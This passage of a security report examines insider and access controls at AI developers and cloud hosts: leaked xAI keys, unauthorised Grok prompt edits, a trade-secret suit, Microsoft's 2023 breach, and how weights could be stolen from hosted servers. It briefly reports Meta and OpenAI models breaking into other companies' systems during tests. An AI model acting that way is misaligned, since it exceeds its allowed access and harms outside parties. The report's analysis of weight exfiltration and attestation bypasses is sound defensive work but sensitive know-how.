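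| Meta model enters another company's systems, 2026 | Internal use | Meta confirmed it in August | A framework promising risk reports on internal use |

### Two leaked keys to xAI's private models

On 2 March 2025 GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for passwords and keys, warned a member of xAI's technical staff that they had exposed an API key in code shared on GitHub. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025).

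For those two months, anyone who found the key could send questions to at least 60 private or specially tuned models. They included an unreleased model called grok-2.5V and a research model with a similar name. xAI seemed to have tuned others on data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Musk's other companies. One was called "tweet-rejector", so xAI presumably built it for X, formerly Twitter.

xAI told GitGuardian to report the problem through its bug bounty programme, which handles reports of security flaws from outsiders. A few hours later the code disappeared from GitHub. That alone wouldn't have stopped anyone who had already copied the key, because a key works until the company revokes it. xAI did not answer questions from KrebsOnSecurity.

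The second leak came on 13 July, when Marko Elez, who worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), published a script on GitHub containing an xAI key. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported the next day that the key gave access to at least 52 models. The script was removed soon after Philippe Caturegli, a security consultant, emailed Elez, but the key still worked when the article appeared.

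This second leak is weaker evidence about unreleased models. The newest model on the list was a version of Grok 4 created on 9 July 2025. The software developer Willison (2026), who keeps a record of AI releases, noted on 10 July that Grok 4 was already on sale. Some of the other 51 models were presumably private.

It is also unclear why a government employee had the key. Elez had worked for several of Musk's companies, so he may have kept it from an earlier job, which would mean xAI had failed to revoke it. Or xAI may have given it to him for his government work. KrebsOnSecurity's two articles describe the first leaker differently, in May as xAI technical staff and in July as "another DOGE employee". Both descriptions could be true, and if so, a list of xAI's employees would not reliably show who could use its private models.

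### What someone could do with a leaked key

An API key lets its holder use a model while the weights stay on the developer's machines. A program sends a question with the key, and xAI's servers check the key, run the model and return an answer. A stranger with the leaked key could have found out what unreleased models could do, tried to extract company data that the tuned models had memorised, or collected enough answers to train an imitation. xAI could stop all of this by revoking the key, but it has no way to take back stolen weights.

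Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's head of marketing, told KrebsOnSecurity that an attacker could also alter a model or plant code in xAI's supply chain. GitGuardian described finding only permission to query the models, and those attacks would require more access than that. Caturegli saw no sign that the first key exposed government or user data, and neither article reports that anyone misused a key.

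Least privilege would probably have limited the damage most. If the first key had given access to only the models its owner needed for work, someone who found it might have reached three or four models instead of 60, even while nobody at xAI knew about the leak. Expiry dates would have helped too, since a key that lasted a week would have been useless by the middle of March. xAI could also have refused requests from outside its own network.

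Another weakness was that the first warning went only to the employee. The key stayed valid for 59 more days. A company that scanned GitHub for its own keys could have found it without relying on one person to read an email.

At the time, xAI's draft framework stated only a general aim of preventing the theft of critical information about its models. The second leak suggests that xAI hadn't fixed how it issued keys after the first. Caturegli called the repetition a sign of "deeper negligence and a broken security culture". He may be right, but leaked keys are common across the software industry, and two cases can't show whether xAI leaks keys more often than its rivals.

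### Changes to Grok's system prompt

In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, confirmed this and blamed an employee, according to techyes' copy of a Verge report, *Grok blocked results saying Musk and Trump ‘spread misinformation’*. The Decoder reported that xAI said the employee had previously worked at OpenAI.

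Babuschkin wrote that the employee had thought the change would help and had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". If so, one engineer could change what Grok told users about the company's founder without anyone else's approval. Outsiders have only xAI's statement as evidence that nobody senior wanted the change.

In the second, more conspicuous case, the version of Grok that replies to posts on X began on 14 May to mention "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, and continued for several hours. The claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide is false. xAI said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that an "unauthorised modification" to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

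By then xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this change got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. So the process seems to have been a rule that staff could skip. A two-person rule works better when software enforces it, for example by blocking a new prompt from going live until a second person approves it.

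xAI never identified the person or explained how the change got through, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* pointed out. This matters because the possible explanations call for different fixes. If an engineer used emergency permissions, xAI needed to restrict those permissions. If a senior person ordered the change, a second approver who reported to that person might not have refused.

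xAI promised three things in response:

- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change
- to add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review
- to have a team on duty around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

### Whether xAI kept its promises

xAI partly kept the promise to publish. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) recorded that xAI regularly released the full prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3 and the bot on X, along with text that it inserts before the prompts of API customers. The institute found no such openness at Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, OpenAI or Google. Of the developers it checked, only Anthropic also published prompts. An undated listing by SourcePulse shows xAI's collection still online about a year after it began.

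But the prompts xAI published were incomplete. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed several instructions in the prompt, including one telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that this text had never appeared in the published prompts. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and he suggested that it publish each new prompt automatically.

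Automatic publication would also help against insiders. Someone who secretly edits the live prompt is unlikely to post the edit on GitHub, so a collection that staff update by hand shows only what the company knows about and chooses to share. In both February and May, users discovered the change through Grok. Babuschkin said xAI deliberately let Grok reveal its instructions, and this may have been a better safeguard than the GitHub collection.

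xAI did publish later fixes. In mid-July 2025 it posted new instructions after users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. The added text told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

There is much less evidence about xAI's promise of stricter review. Either reviewers approved the instructions that xAI blamed in July, which the company itself came to regard as dangerous, or nobody reviewed them and xAI had broken its promise within two months. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quoted, doubted that a prompt was the whole explanation, because small prompt changes don't push other companies' models into racism. If Bicking is right, xAI had also trained the model badly, and a second approver for prompts would have fixed only part of the problem.

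Outsiders can't check whether the monitoring team exists or how quickly it acts. xAI also hasn't written the promise of review into its framework, so California lacks the most direct way to enforce it.

### xAI's case against a former engineer

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, for stealing trade secrets. Li has denied wrongdoing, according to Konduparty (2026), and no court appears to have decided whether the main allegations are true.

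Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped train Grok. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), Li renamed and compressed confidential files, copied them from a work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025, and deleted system logs to hide the copying. Li resigned three days later, left on 1 August, and was due to start at OpenAI on 19 August. xAI says it found the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from security software. It also says that Li, with a lawyer present, admitted in a handwritten statement to taking the files.

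If this account is accurate, xAI's monitoring software was supposed to detect and prevent such copying, but apparently it only recorded it. The record survived Li's alleged attempt to erase the evidence, presumably because the software stored it somewhere other than the laptop. No one at xAI acted on the record until 17 days later, ten days after Li had left.

xAI's exit procedure relied on trust. The company had Li sign a certificate saying that all company material had been returned, and it says it therefore let Li leave without further investigation. If staff had checked the logs after Li resigned, they could have found the copying while Li was still an employee.

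xAI describes Li's access to confidential information as "restricted and controlled", but also says that Li had access to components "across the entirety of xAI's technology stack". Both can be true of an engineer with a very broad job. A reader who saw only the first phrase, which could easily appear in a safety framework, would probably imagine something much narrower.

xAI doesn't appear to accuse Li of taking weights. It lists them among its trade secrets, but describes what Li took only as "cutting-edge AI technologies" and similar. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) refers to an alleged theft of xAI's "entire code base". Weights would also have been harder to move unnoticed. Those of Grok-1, which xAI released in 2024, made a download of 318 gigabytes, far more than source code usually takes up.

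xAI disclosed more about its insider controls in the lawsuit than in its framework at the time. It told the court that it checked the backgrounds of employees and contractors who might access its data, trained and tested staff who handled sensitive data, and encrypted their devices. It also said it used NIST 800-171 as a baseline and had passed a SOC 2 Type II audit, both of which it names in its current framework. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret, so xAI had a strong reason to describe these controls and an incentive to present them favorably. If the controls were in place by July 2025, they didn't prevent the copying that xAI alleges.

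In the same month it sued Li, xAI published the framework saying that its security could stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. If the allegations are true and the files were critical, an employee had stolen such information a few weeks earlier. xAI could argue that only weights count as critical, but it would then have to explain in court why the other files were so valuable.

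In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California told Li to hand over devices and accounts for examination. It also barred Li from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that its files were gone. The order was an emergency measure due to expire in October 2025 unless extended, and the court did not find that Li had stolen anything. Li's lawyer accepted that the court would issue an order, but objected that parts of it could force Li to give evidence in a possible criminal case.

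xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that several former employees had taken confidential information, including source code, to their new jobs there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit on 15 June 2026 and barred xAI from filing it again, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). She ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that Li disclosed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. The ruling concerns OpenAI's responsibility and leaves open whether Li copied the files.

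Some insider theft would never appear in a file log. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions about the company's technology. That allegation, too, is so far unproven.

### Customers' files on xAI's servers

In July 2026 users discovered that Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, could upload a user's whole working folder to xAI's cloud storage. Willison wrote that one user who ran it in their home folder reported that it uploaded their login keys, password database, documents, photos and videos. xAI stopped storing users' data by default, promised to delete what it had collected, and published the tool's code.

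xAI's current framework, which promises least privilege for personal data and user content, had taken effect two weeks earlier. Nothing suggests that xAI's employees read the uploaded files. But least privilege limits only which employees can open the data a company holds, not how much the company collects. With each extra password database in storage, a dishonest employee with access could do more harm.

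### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta announced the first LLaMA language model in February 2023. It gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved case by case, and allowed only non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone could then download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it couldn't recall the ones people already had.

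The leaker was presumably an approved researcher, or someone who got the files from one. Approved researchers are insiders only in a loose sense, because their access comes from a licence rather than a job. The leak is therefore little evidence of whether Meta's own engineers could have taken the weights. It does show the weakness of approving people individually and giving each a complete copy, since any one of them can leak it.

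When the first Llama model leaked, Meta had no safety framework, and the White House commitments on unreleased weights were still months away. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download, so it evidently didn't consider the leak a disaster. A similar leak of Muse Spark would be more serious, because Meta's safety rating for that model assumes that users don't have the weights.

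### A Meta model enters another company's systems

In August 2026 Meta confirmed that one of its models had got into another company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face the month before.

Testing is a form of internal use. Employees choose the model, give it tools and a task, and decide which networks it can reach. In this test, Meta's staff were responsible for keeping the model inside the test environment, whatever it did, and their precautions failed at least once. The incident isn't evidence that an employee meant any harm, but a malicious employee would benefit from the same weakness, because a model that can reach the internet from inside a company can attack outsiders on a person's instructions as well as by accident.

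Meta had anticipated some of this in its April 2026 framework, which treated loss of control as a risk of internal use. But four months before the incident became public, some of the monitoring the framework described apparently didn't exist yet.

### Sabotage at ByteDance

The clearest case of deliberate tampering comes from the Chinese company ByteDance, which said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It denied that the interference had affected its commercial products and said online rumours exaggerated the scale of the damage. It later sued the former intern for damages.

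A ByteDance intern evidently had enough access to disrupt training, and outsiders couldn't have learned this from anything the company had published. Two months after its statement about the incident, ByteDance signed China's AI Safety Commitments, which don't cover which employees can interfere with a model during training.

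## The official review of Microsoft's 2023 breach and what Microsoft changed

In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials by exploiting weaknesses in Microsoft's cloud. The US government asked its Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private security experts, to investigate. The Board questioned Microsoft for months, so its report describes the company's internal controls in far more detail than Microsoft's own policies do.

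### How the hackers forged access to email

When someone signs in to an online service, the service checks their password and gives their browser a token, a digital pass that the browser presents with each later request. The service signs every token with a secret string called a signing key, and its other systems check the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who has the signing key can therefore make working tokens for every account the key covers, without knowing any passwords.

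The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the attack worked because of two mistakes:

1. The key should have stopped working years earlier. Microsoft planned to retire it in March 2021, but it was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it gave up doing so that year after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm to warn staff that an old key was still active.
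2. A consumer key should have opened only consumer mail. Microsoft had started listing its consumer and business keys in one place, but hadn't properly updated the software that told them apart. Business mail therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key.

Together, these mistakes gave Storm-0558 access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. It used this access selectively, against 22 organisations and just over 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

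The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023 its security staff saw unusual access to its mail, and the next day an alarm they had built went off several times. The alarm relied on a detailed log of mailbox access that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence, which few of the other victims had. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and did not realise until 26 June that someone was signing tokens with its own key.

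When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key. The company had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider while Microsoft was creating the key. Microsoft considered an insider unlikely, and its investigation found no sign of one. But it lacked the logs that could have shown how the key got out, so that finding is weak evidence that no insider was involved.

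Microsoft's leading theory is that Storm-0558 stole the key after using an engineer's access to enter Microsoft's corporate network. The engineer worked at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft believes the hackers had already broken into the engineer's device. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer access to its network, and in 2021 the hackers copied one of the engineer's tokens and used it to get in. They looked for documents about Microsoft's identity systems, but no direct evidence connects this break-in to the stolen key.

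Controls on insiders are useful even at a company where every employee is honest, because a hacker who uses an employee's account can look like an employee in the company's monitoring.

### What the Board concluded

The Board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was "inadequate". Replacing keys automatically would have made the 2016 key useless by 2023, and an alarm for old keys might have prompted someone to retire it. Each technical measure the Board recommended was already in use at one or more large cloud companies. Google, for example, records many of the tokens it issues in a database, so it can reject tokens it didn't issue.

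This comparison makes it hard to argue that the necessary defences were impractical. The Board relied on companies' voluntary briefings, so Google and Amazon may have described their own systems favourably. But its main findings about Microsoft rest largely on facts Microsoft itself supplied.

The Board also criticised what Microsoft told the public. In a blog post of 6 September 2023, Microsoft said the hackers had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory that a computer saves when the program fails. Microsoft soon realised it had no crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but didn't correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly.

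Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft had found and fixed the cause would underestimate their own risk. Microsoft assured the British government that it had strong identity controls in October 2023, when it had not yet corrected the inaccurate post.

The Board made 25 recommendations. It wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reforms with deadlines, and to consider delaying new features until security had improved substantially. Its recommendations for all cloud companies included these:

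- replace signing keys automatically and often
- log all access to private keys, and continuously check the logs for misuse by insiders or outsiders
- keep those logs for at least two years after a key expires
- give customers free logs of access to their data, including access by the cloud company itself
- promptly correct significant errors in public statements.

The Board also asked CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, to check every year which of these practices the major cloud companies follow. CISA would publish the results and name any company that refused to answer, which would give outsiders an independent check on Microsoft's claims. The Board can no longer press for these reviews because, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported, the Trump administration has disbanded it.

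### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its main reform programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, before the Board reported. The programme has 28 objectives in six areas, ranging from sign-in systems to the speed of repairs. Several directly concern insider access. Microsoft wants to keep signing keys in protected hardware and replace them automatically, and to stop software from using long-lived passwords and keys, which employees can copy or leak. It also aims to give each account only the access it needs, and to let staff reach the production systems that serve customers only from locked-down computers.

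Microsoft soon dealt with the most obvious cause of the 2023 breach. In its first progress report, in September 2024, it said that its consumer and business systems now stored signing keys in hardware and replaced them automatically, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gives the headline numbers from the latest report, which is from July 2026. The table combines these with figures from the two 2025 reports, including a count of engineering effort from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025).

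| What Microsoft reports | Latest figure found | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in that resists phishing | 99.97% of user and device pairs (July 2026) | Coverage of a control |
| Credentials kept from working across separate environments | 98.7% (July 2026) | Coverage of a control |
| Machines that sign business tokens moved to more secure hardware | About 95% (November 2025) | Coverage of a control |
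| Passwords and keys left in code or settings | About 99.5% found and fixed (November 2025) | Coverage, but only of those Microsoft can detect |
| Services that keep security logs in the standard format | Over 72% (November 2025) | Coverage of a control |
| Reduction of high-privilege access | 78% complete (November 2025) | Progress through Microsoft's own plan |
| Unused apps removed | 1.4 million (July 2026) | Activity |
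| Automatic threat detections | Over 350 (July 2026) | Activity |
| Engineering effort | Equal to 34,000 engineers for 11 months (April 2025) | Activity |

The activity counts are weak evidence of better security. Removing 1.4 million unused apps gives hackers fewer ways in, but Microsoft doesn't say how many remain. Microsoft also spent a lot of money on the work of 34,000 engineers, but it could have spent that money badly.

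The percentages are more useful because they show how much of the company a control covers, though not how often it stops an attack. The most impressive one is for phishing-resistant sign-in, which wouldn't have stopped the 2023 breach because Storm-0558 forged its tokens and never had to sign in. A better defence is to check whether Microsoft really issued each token. In November 2025, Microsoft reported only "high coverage for critical tokens" on that objective, without a number.

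Microsoft also rates its own progress. Its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) listed five objectives as nearing completion and 12 as having made significant progress. Its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) listed three as having reached their target, three as nearing completion and 12 as having made significant progress. The number with at least significant progress therefore rose by only one in eight months, from 17 to 18. If there are still 28 objectives, the other ten have made less progress.

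### Whether anyone outside checks the figures

Microsoft produces these figures itself, and its summaries don't name an outside auditor. Rob Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its basic security. He sat on the Board, so his opinion carries some weight, but he wrote days after the Board's report came out and wasn't auditing the programme.

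Renee Dudley, a ProPublica reporter, described a meeting in May 2026 at which Microsoft managers said Anthropic's Mythos model was finding bugs faster than the company could fix them. In April it had found 90 critical bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. These bugs show that a company can meet its sign-in targets and still have serious weaknesses elsewhere. They don't show that the reforms failed, since Mythos would presumably find many bugs in any large, old program.

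Even a government reviewer can struggle to check Microsoft's claims. FedRAMP, the US programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, began reviewing Microsoft's GCC High in 2020. GCC High handles sensitive government data, and FedRAMP wanted diagrams of where Microsoft encrypted that data. ProPublica found that FedRAMP still didn't have them after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions. In late 2024 the reviewers reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

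FedRAMP approved the product anyway, with conditions, largely because so many agencies already used it. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation, and its main negotiator said there was no standard for the diagrams.

Microsoft also hired and paid the outside firms that assessed GCC High. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, two of them privately admitted that they couldn't get the information they needed from Microsoft. One of the firms, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet. The dispute is a reason to ask what an assessor saw before relying on a security certificate, though it doesn't concern the Secure Future Initiative's figures.

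### Engineers in China and their digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft engineers in China had helped maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft wanted to use its global workforce, so it had Americans with security clearances, called digital escorts, carry out the foreign engineers' instructions.

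An engineer in China would ask to work on a problem, and an escort in the United States would join them on a video call. The engineer sent commands, and the escort entered them into the government's system. Many escorts worked for staffing companies, and one job advertisement offered $18 an hour. The job required a security clearance, but technical skills were only "highly preferred". A former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system said that if someone gave a harmful program an innocent name, the escorts "would have no idea".

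This resembled a two-person rule, since no foreign engineer could act alone, but the escort often couldn't judge what they were approving. The escort could still record the session, stop it if something looked wrong and serve as a witness. Microsoft said that foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that an internal review called Lockbox checked requests for safety. ProPublica didn't find that any of the engineers had carried out an attack.

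Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. ProPublica obtained a 125-page security plan that the company gave the Defense Department in February 2025. It reported that the plan described "escorted access" for staff who hadn't passed screening, but didn't mention that some of them were foreigners working in China or that the escorts could be contractors. The officials who accepted the plan may therefore have approved the practice without knowing these details.

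The Cyber Safety Review Board also missed the use of escorts. Two former members told ProPublica that they didn't recall the Board ever discussing it, although Microsoft cooperated fully with the Board's investigation of an attack by Chinese hackers. The practice continued for about 20 months after Microsoft launched the Secure Future Initiative. The published measures could easily have failed to reveal it, because an escort with a secure sign-in and a locked-down computer would count as a success on both.

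Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department work within days of the first article. ProPublica then found that these engineers had also maintained systems for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, and Microsoft later stopped using them across government systems. It continued to defend the escort sessions as closely monitored.

ProPublica reported that in August 2025 the Pentagon sent Microsoft a formal letter about a "breach of trust", opened an investigation and ordered an outside audit of the programme. In September it banned cloud suppliers from using staff in China on Pentagon systems. Its new rules also require escorts to be technically qualified and companies to log the maintenance that foreign engineers do. That December, Congress passed into law a ban covering China and other adversarial countries, according to *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting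 China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025).

### What this means for Microsoft's AI models

The Board didn't examine model weights, and the 2023 breach doesn't show that Microsoft would lose them as easily as it lost a signing key. The key was small enough to write on paper, so limits on outgoing data, which help protect the much larger weights, wouldn't have stopped its theft.

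The logging failure is more directly relevant to insider access because, without good records of who accessed its weights, Microsoft would have the same trouble identifying an employee who copied a model.

The Secure Future Initiative has probably made such a theft harder. It is also the best public guide to the baseline security that Microsoft's AI framework does not describe. Microsoft said that by November 2025 it required locked-down computers for all staff access to production systems, made administrators request extra privileges when they needed them, and kept central security logs for two years. Microsoft had told the OECD that it grants access only when people need it, so its statements on this point are at least consistent.

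Still, none of the initiative's listed objectives mentions model weights, and Microsoft doesn't say how completely the objectives cover the machines that train and store its models. In November 2025, up to 28% of its services didn't yet fully meet its logging standard, and outsiders can't tell whether these included the systems that hold its AI models. The objectives also don't limit how many employees can copy a model or specify who may use one before release.

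The escort case is a reason to read the AI policies of Microsoft and other companies with caution. "Access is role-based and monitored" would have been a fair description of the escort system, because only cleared staff could enter commands and Microsoft recorded the sessions. The security plan's statement about escorted access was also accurate, but it left out the facts officials most needed. If an AI developer promises that a second person must approve every copy of its weights, it should also say who that person is and whether they know enough to recognise a request they should refuse.

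## Whether cloud companies' staff can reach the models they host

The most capable models in Microsoft's and Amazon's data centres belong to other developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A dishonest administrator at Microsoft or Amazon could therefore probably do more damage with one of those models than with any of the company's own.

### Who hosts whom

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, using Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic’s AI Push Signals Major Shift for Channel Partners*. Using several kinds of chip complicates security, because a protection built into Nvidia's chips doesn't protect a copy of Claude running on Amazon's chips.

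In May 2026 Anthropic also began renting from SpaceX, which had bought xAI that February, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic would take all of the Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, while xAI would keep using Colossus 2.

SpaceX's prospectus describes a deal with Anthropic for capacity in two clusters, at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude* identifies the clusters as Colossus and Colossus II. If that is right, Anthropic rents machines at the site that xAI uses for Grok, so Claude and xAI's engineers lack the distance that separate sites would provide. xAI's framework doesn't cover what the company's staff can reach on machines rented to others.

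| Developer | Outside hosts | The hosts' other interests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX | All four build competing models; Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and others | Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and has rights to its models |
| xAI | Microsoft, which sells access to Grok | Microsoft builds competing models |
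| Meta | CoreWeave and others, alongside Meta's own data centres | CoreWeave mainly rents out computing power |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Microsoft and Amazon, for some open-weight models | Anyone can already download these weights |

Anthropic can't easily leave its cloud hosts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Anthropic also plans to have its own data centres. These would reduce its reliance on cloud companies' staff, but it would still rely on some outsiders, since it is working with another company, Fluidstack, to build some of its infrastructure.

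### From the disk to the chip

A host normally stores a model's weights as encrypted files. To run the model, a server fetches the files, gets the key from a separate key service and decrypts them. It then copies the weights into the memory of its AI chips, where they stay for as long as the model is running. Each step exposes the weights to different people:

| Where the weights are | Who might reach them | Main defence |
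|---|---|---|
| On disk | An administrator who can use the key as well as read the files | Encryption, with tight control of the keys |
| In the server's main memory | An administrator who controls the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine among customers | No administrator login, or encrypted memory |
| On the way to the AI chips | A technician who attaches a recording device | Encrypted connections inside the server |
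| In the AI chips' memory | Someone who controls the server's software or can exploit the chip directly | Chips that shut out the host's software |
| Anywhere the serving software can read them | Someone who gets a malicious update installed | Review of code, signed updates and attestation |

Malicious updates to the software that runs a model are especially hard to defend against, because that software needs to read the model's weights. Such an update could send a copy of the weights elsewhere or quietly change the model's answers.

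A technician who attaches a device to one chip might capture only part of the weights, because large models run across many chips. Technicians also often can't log in to the machines they handle, and many of the administrators who can log in never enter the building. Amazon deliberately keeps these jobs separate. An attack becomes easier if a technician and an administrator work together, or if a senior manager orders both to help.

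### Encryption, confidential computing and attestation

Encryption at rest protects stored weights, but only until a server decrypts them for use. Confidential computing is meant to protect them after that. The processor encrypts the memory of a customer's virtual machine with a key that the hypervisor can't read, so an administrator who copies that memory gets only scrambled data. A model needs similar protection on the AI chips that run it, and Nvidia introduced a confidential mode for this with its H100 chip.

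Attestation gives the developer evidence of what software a machine is running before it hands over the key:

1. As the machine starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing the software changes the fingerprint.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a secret key that ordinary software can't read.
3. The developer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions.
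4. If they match, the service releases the key that decrypts the weights.

If an administrator altered the software, the machine couldn't open the files. But attestation doesn't verify that approved software is safe. If the host controls the list of approved versions, its staff could approve one that leaks the weights.

Physical access is another weakness. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack using a device that cost less than $1,000 to build. They placed the device between a server's processor and memory and extracted the keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation, which could let an attacker make an unprotected machine look protected. The attack also undermined Nvidia's confidential mode, which relies partly on the processor's attestation. An administrator couldn't do this remotely, but a technician with enough time alone with a server might.

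### What Amazon means by "zero operator access"

Amazon's Nitro system moves most of the hypervisor's work, such as handling storage and network traffic, onto separate hardware. Amazon says it designed the system so that no person can access this hardware or the server's main board. Trusted administrators in a conventional data centre can often log in to the machine running a customer's software, but Nitro is supposed to have no such login, even for maintenance.

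Amazon applies the label "zero operator access" to its Nitro-based rental servers, its key service and two services that run customers' software. The key service matters because locking staff out of a server would do little good if they could get the encryption keys elsewhere. Not all of Amazon's other services meet this standard. For those that don't, staff mostly use tools that run pre-approved operations. Amazon allows direct access in emergencies, after checks, and logs what the operator does.

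The security company NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design for Amazon and published its report in 2023. It examined specific claims, including that Amazon's employees can't log in to the host machines, that no administrative tool reveals customers' content, and that the machines run only signed software. It found no gaps in the design that would undermine those claims.

This is much better evidence than Amazon's word alone, and none of the other companies' frameworks compared here cites anything similar about operator access. But a design review shows that a system would keep staff out if Amazon built and ran it as described. It doesn't show that every machine matches the design today. NCC Group also did its review before Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which Anthropic uses, were generally available.

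Amazon doesn't fully explain how it protects weights on AI chips. It says servers with its Graviton processors encrypt all data in memory and on the fast connections inside the machine. It also says its AI servers use Nitro and have "confidential computing properties", but not whether they encrypt the AI chips' own memory. Such encryption could matter a great deal against a technician with the right equipment, though it would make little difference against an administrator who has no way to log in.

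Amazon relies partly on ordinary physical security to guard against technicians. It lets in only screened staff with specific approvals, films them, and keeps access records for at least ten years. It also ships assembled racks to central depots instead of directly to a region, so that someone who tampers with a rack can't easily choose where it will end up. These measures should deter theft and help investigators, though a manager who could falsify the records would weaken them.

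Nitro also can't eliminate the risk from the people who write its software. Under Amazon's two-person rule for code, one rogue engineer would have to get malicious code past a reviewer, but two working together might be able to get it through.

### Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure

Bedrock is Amazon's service for using many developers' models through one API. Amazon says in its documentation that it copies each developer's model into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and runs, and that the developer can't access those accounts. This stops Anthropic, for example, from reading the prompts of Bedrock's customers. Nitro protects whoever rents a server from the people who run the hardware, but on Bedrock the renter is Amazon's own Bedrock team. Nitro alone therefore doesn't stop that team's administrators from reaching the weights.

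Amazon has addressed staff access with Mantle, a newer system for running models on Bedrock. Amazon says Mantle has no remote login for operators, accepts only signed software, and uses attestation for the parts that handle weights and prompts. If it works as described, it keeps operators from reaching the models that run on it. But Amazon still writes and approves the software, so developers have to trust its reviewers to catch a malicious update.

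Confidential computing is optional on Azure, whereas Amazon presents Nitro's protections as the default. Azure's confidential machines use the memory encryption in AMD's and Intel's processors. In 2024 Microsoft added a version with one Nvidia H100 per virtual machine, which provided far too little memory for the largest models. Customers who use Microsoft's attestation service rely on Microsoft to check its own machines, but they can verify the hardware's reports themselves instead.

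Neither Microsoft nor the developers seem to have said publicly whether OpenAI's models or Claude run in this mode. If the models don't, their protection from Azure's staff depends mainly on permissions, logs and supervision. Microsoft's digital escorts often entered commands they didn't understand, which is a reason to want more detail about how that supervision works.

### Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's models

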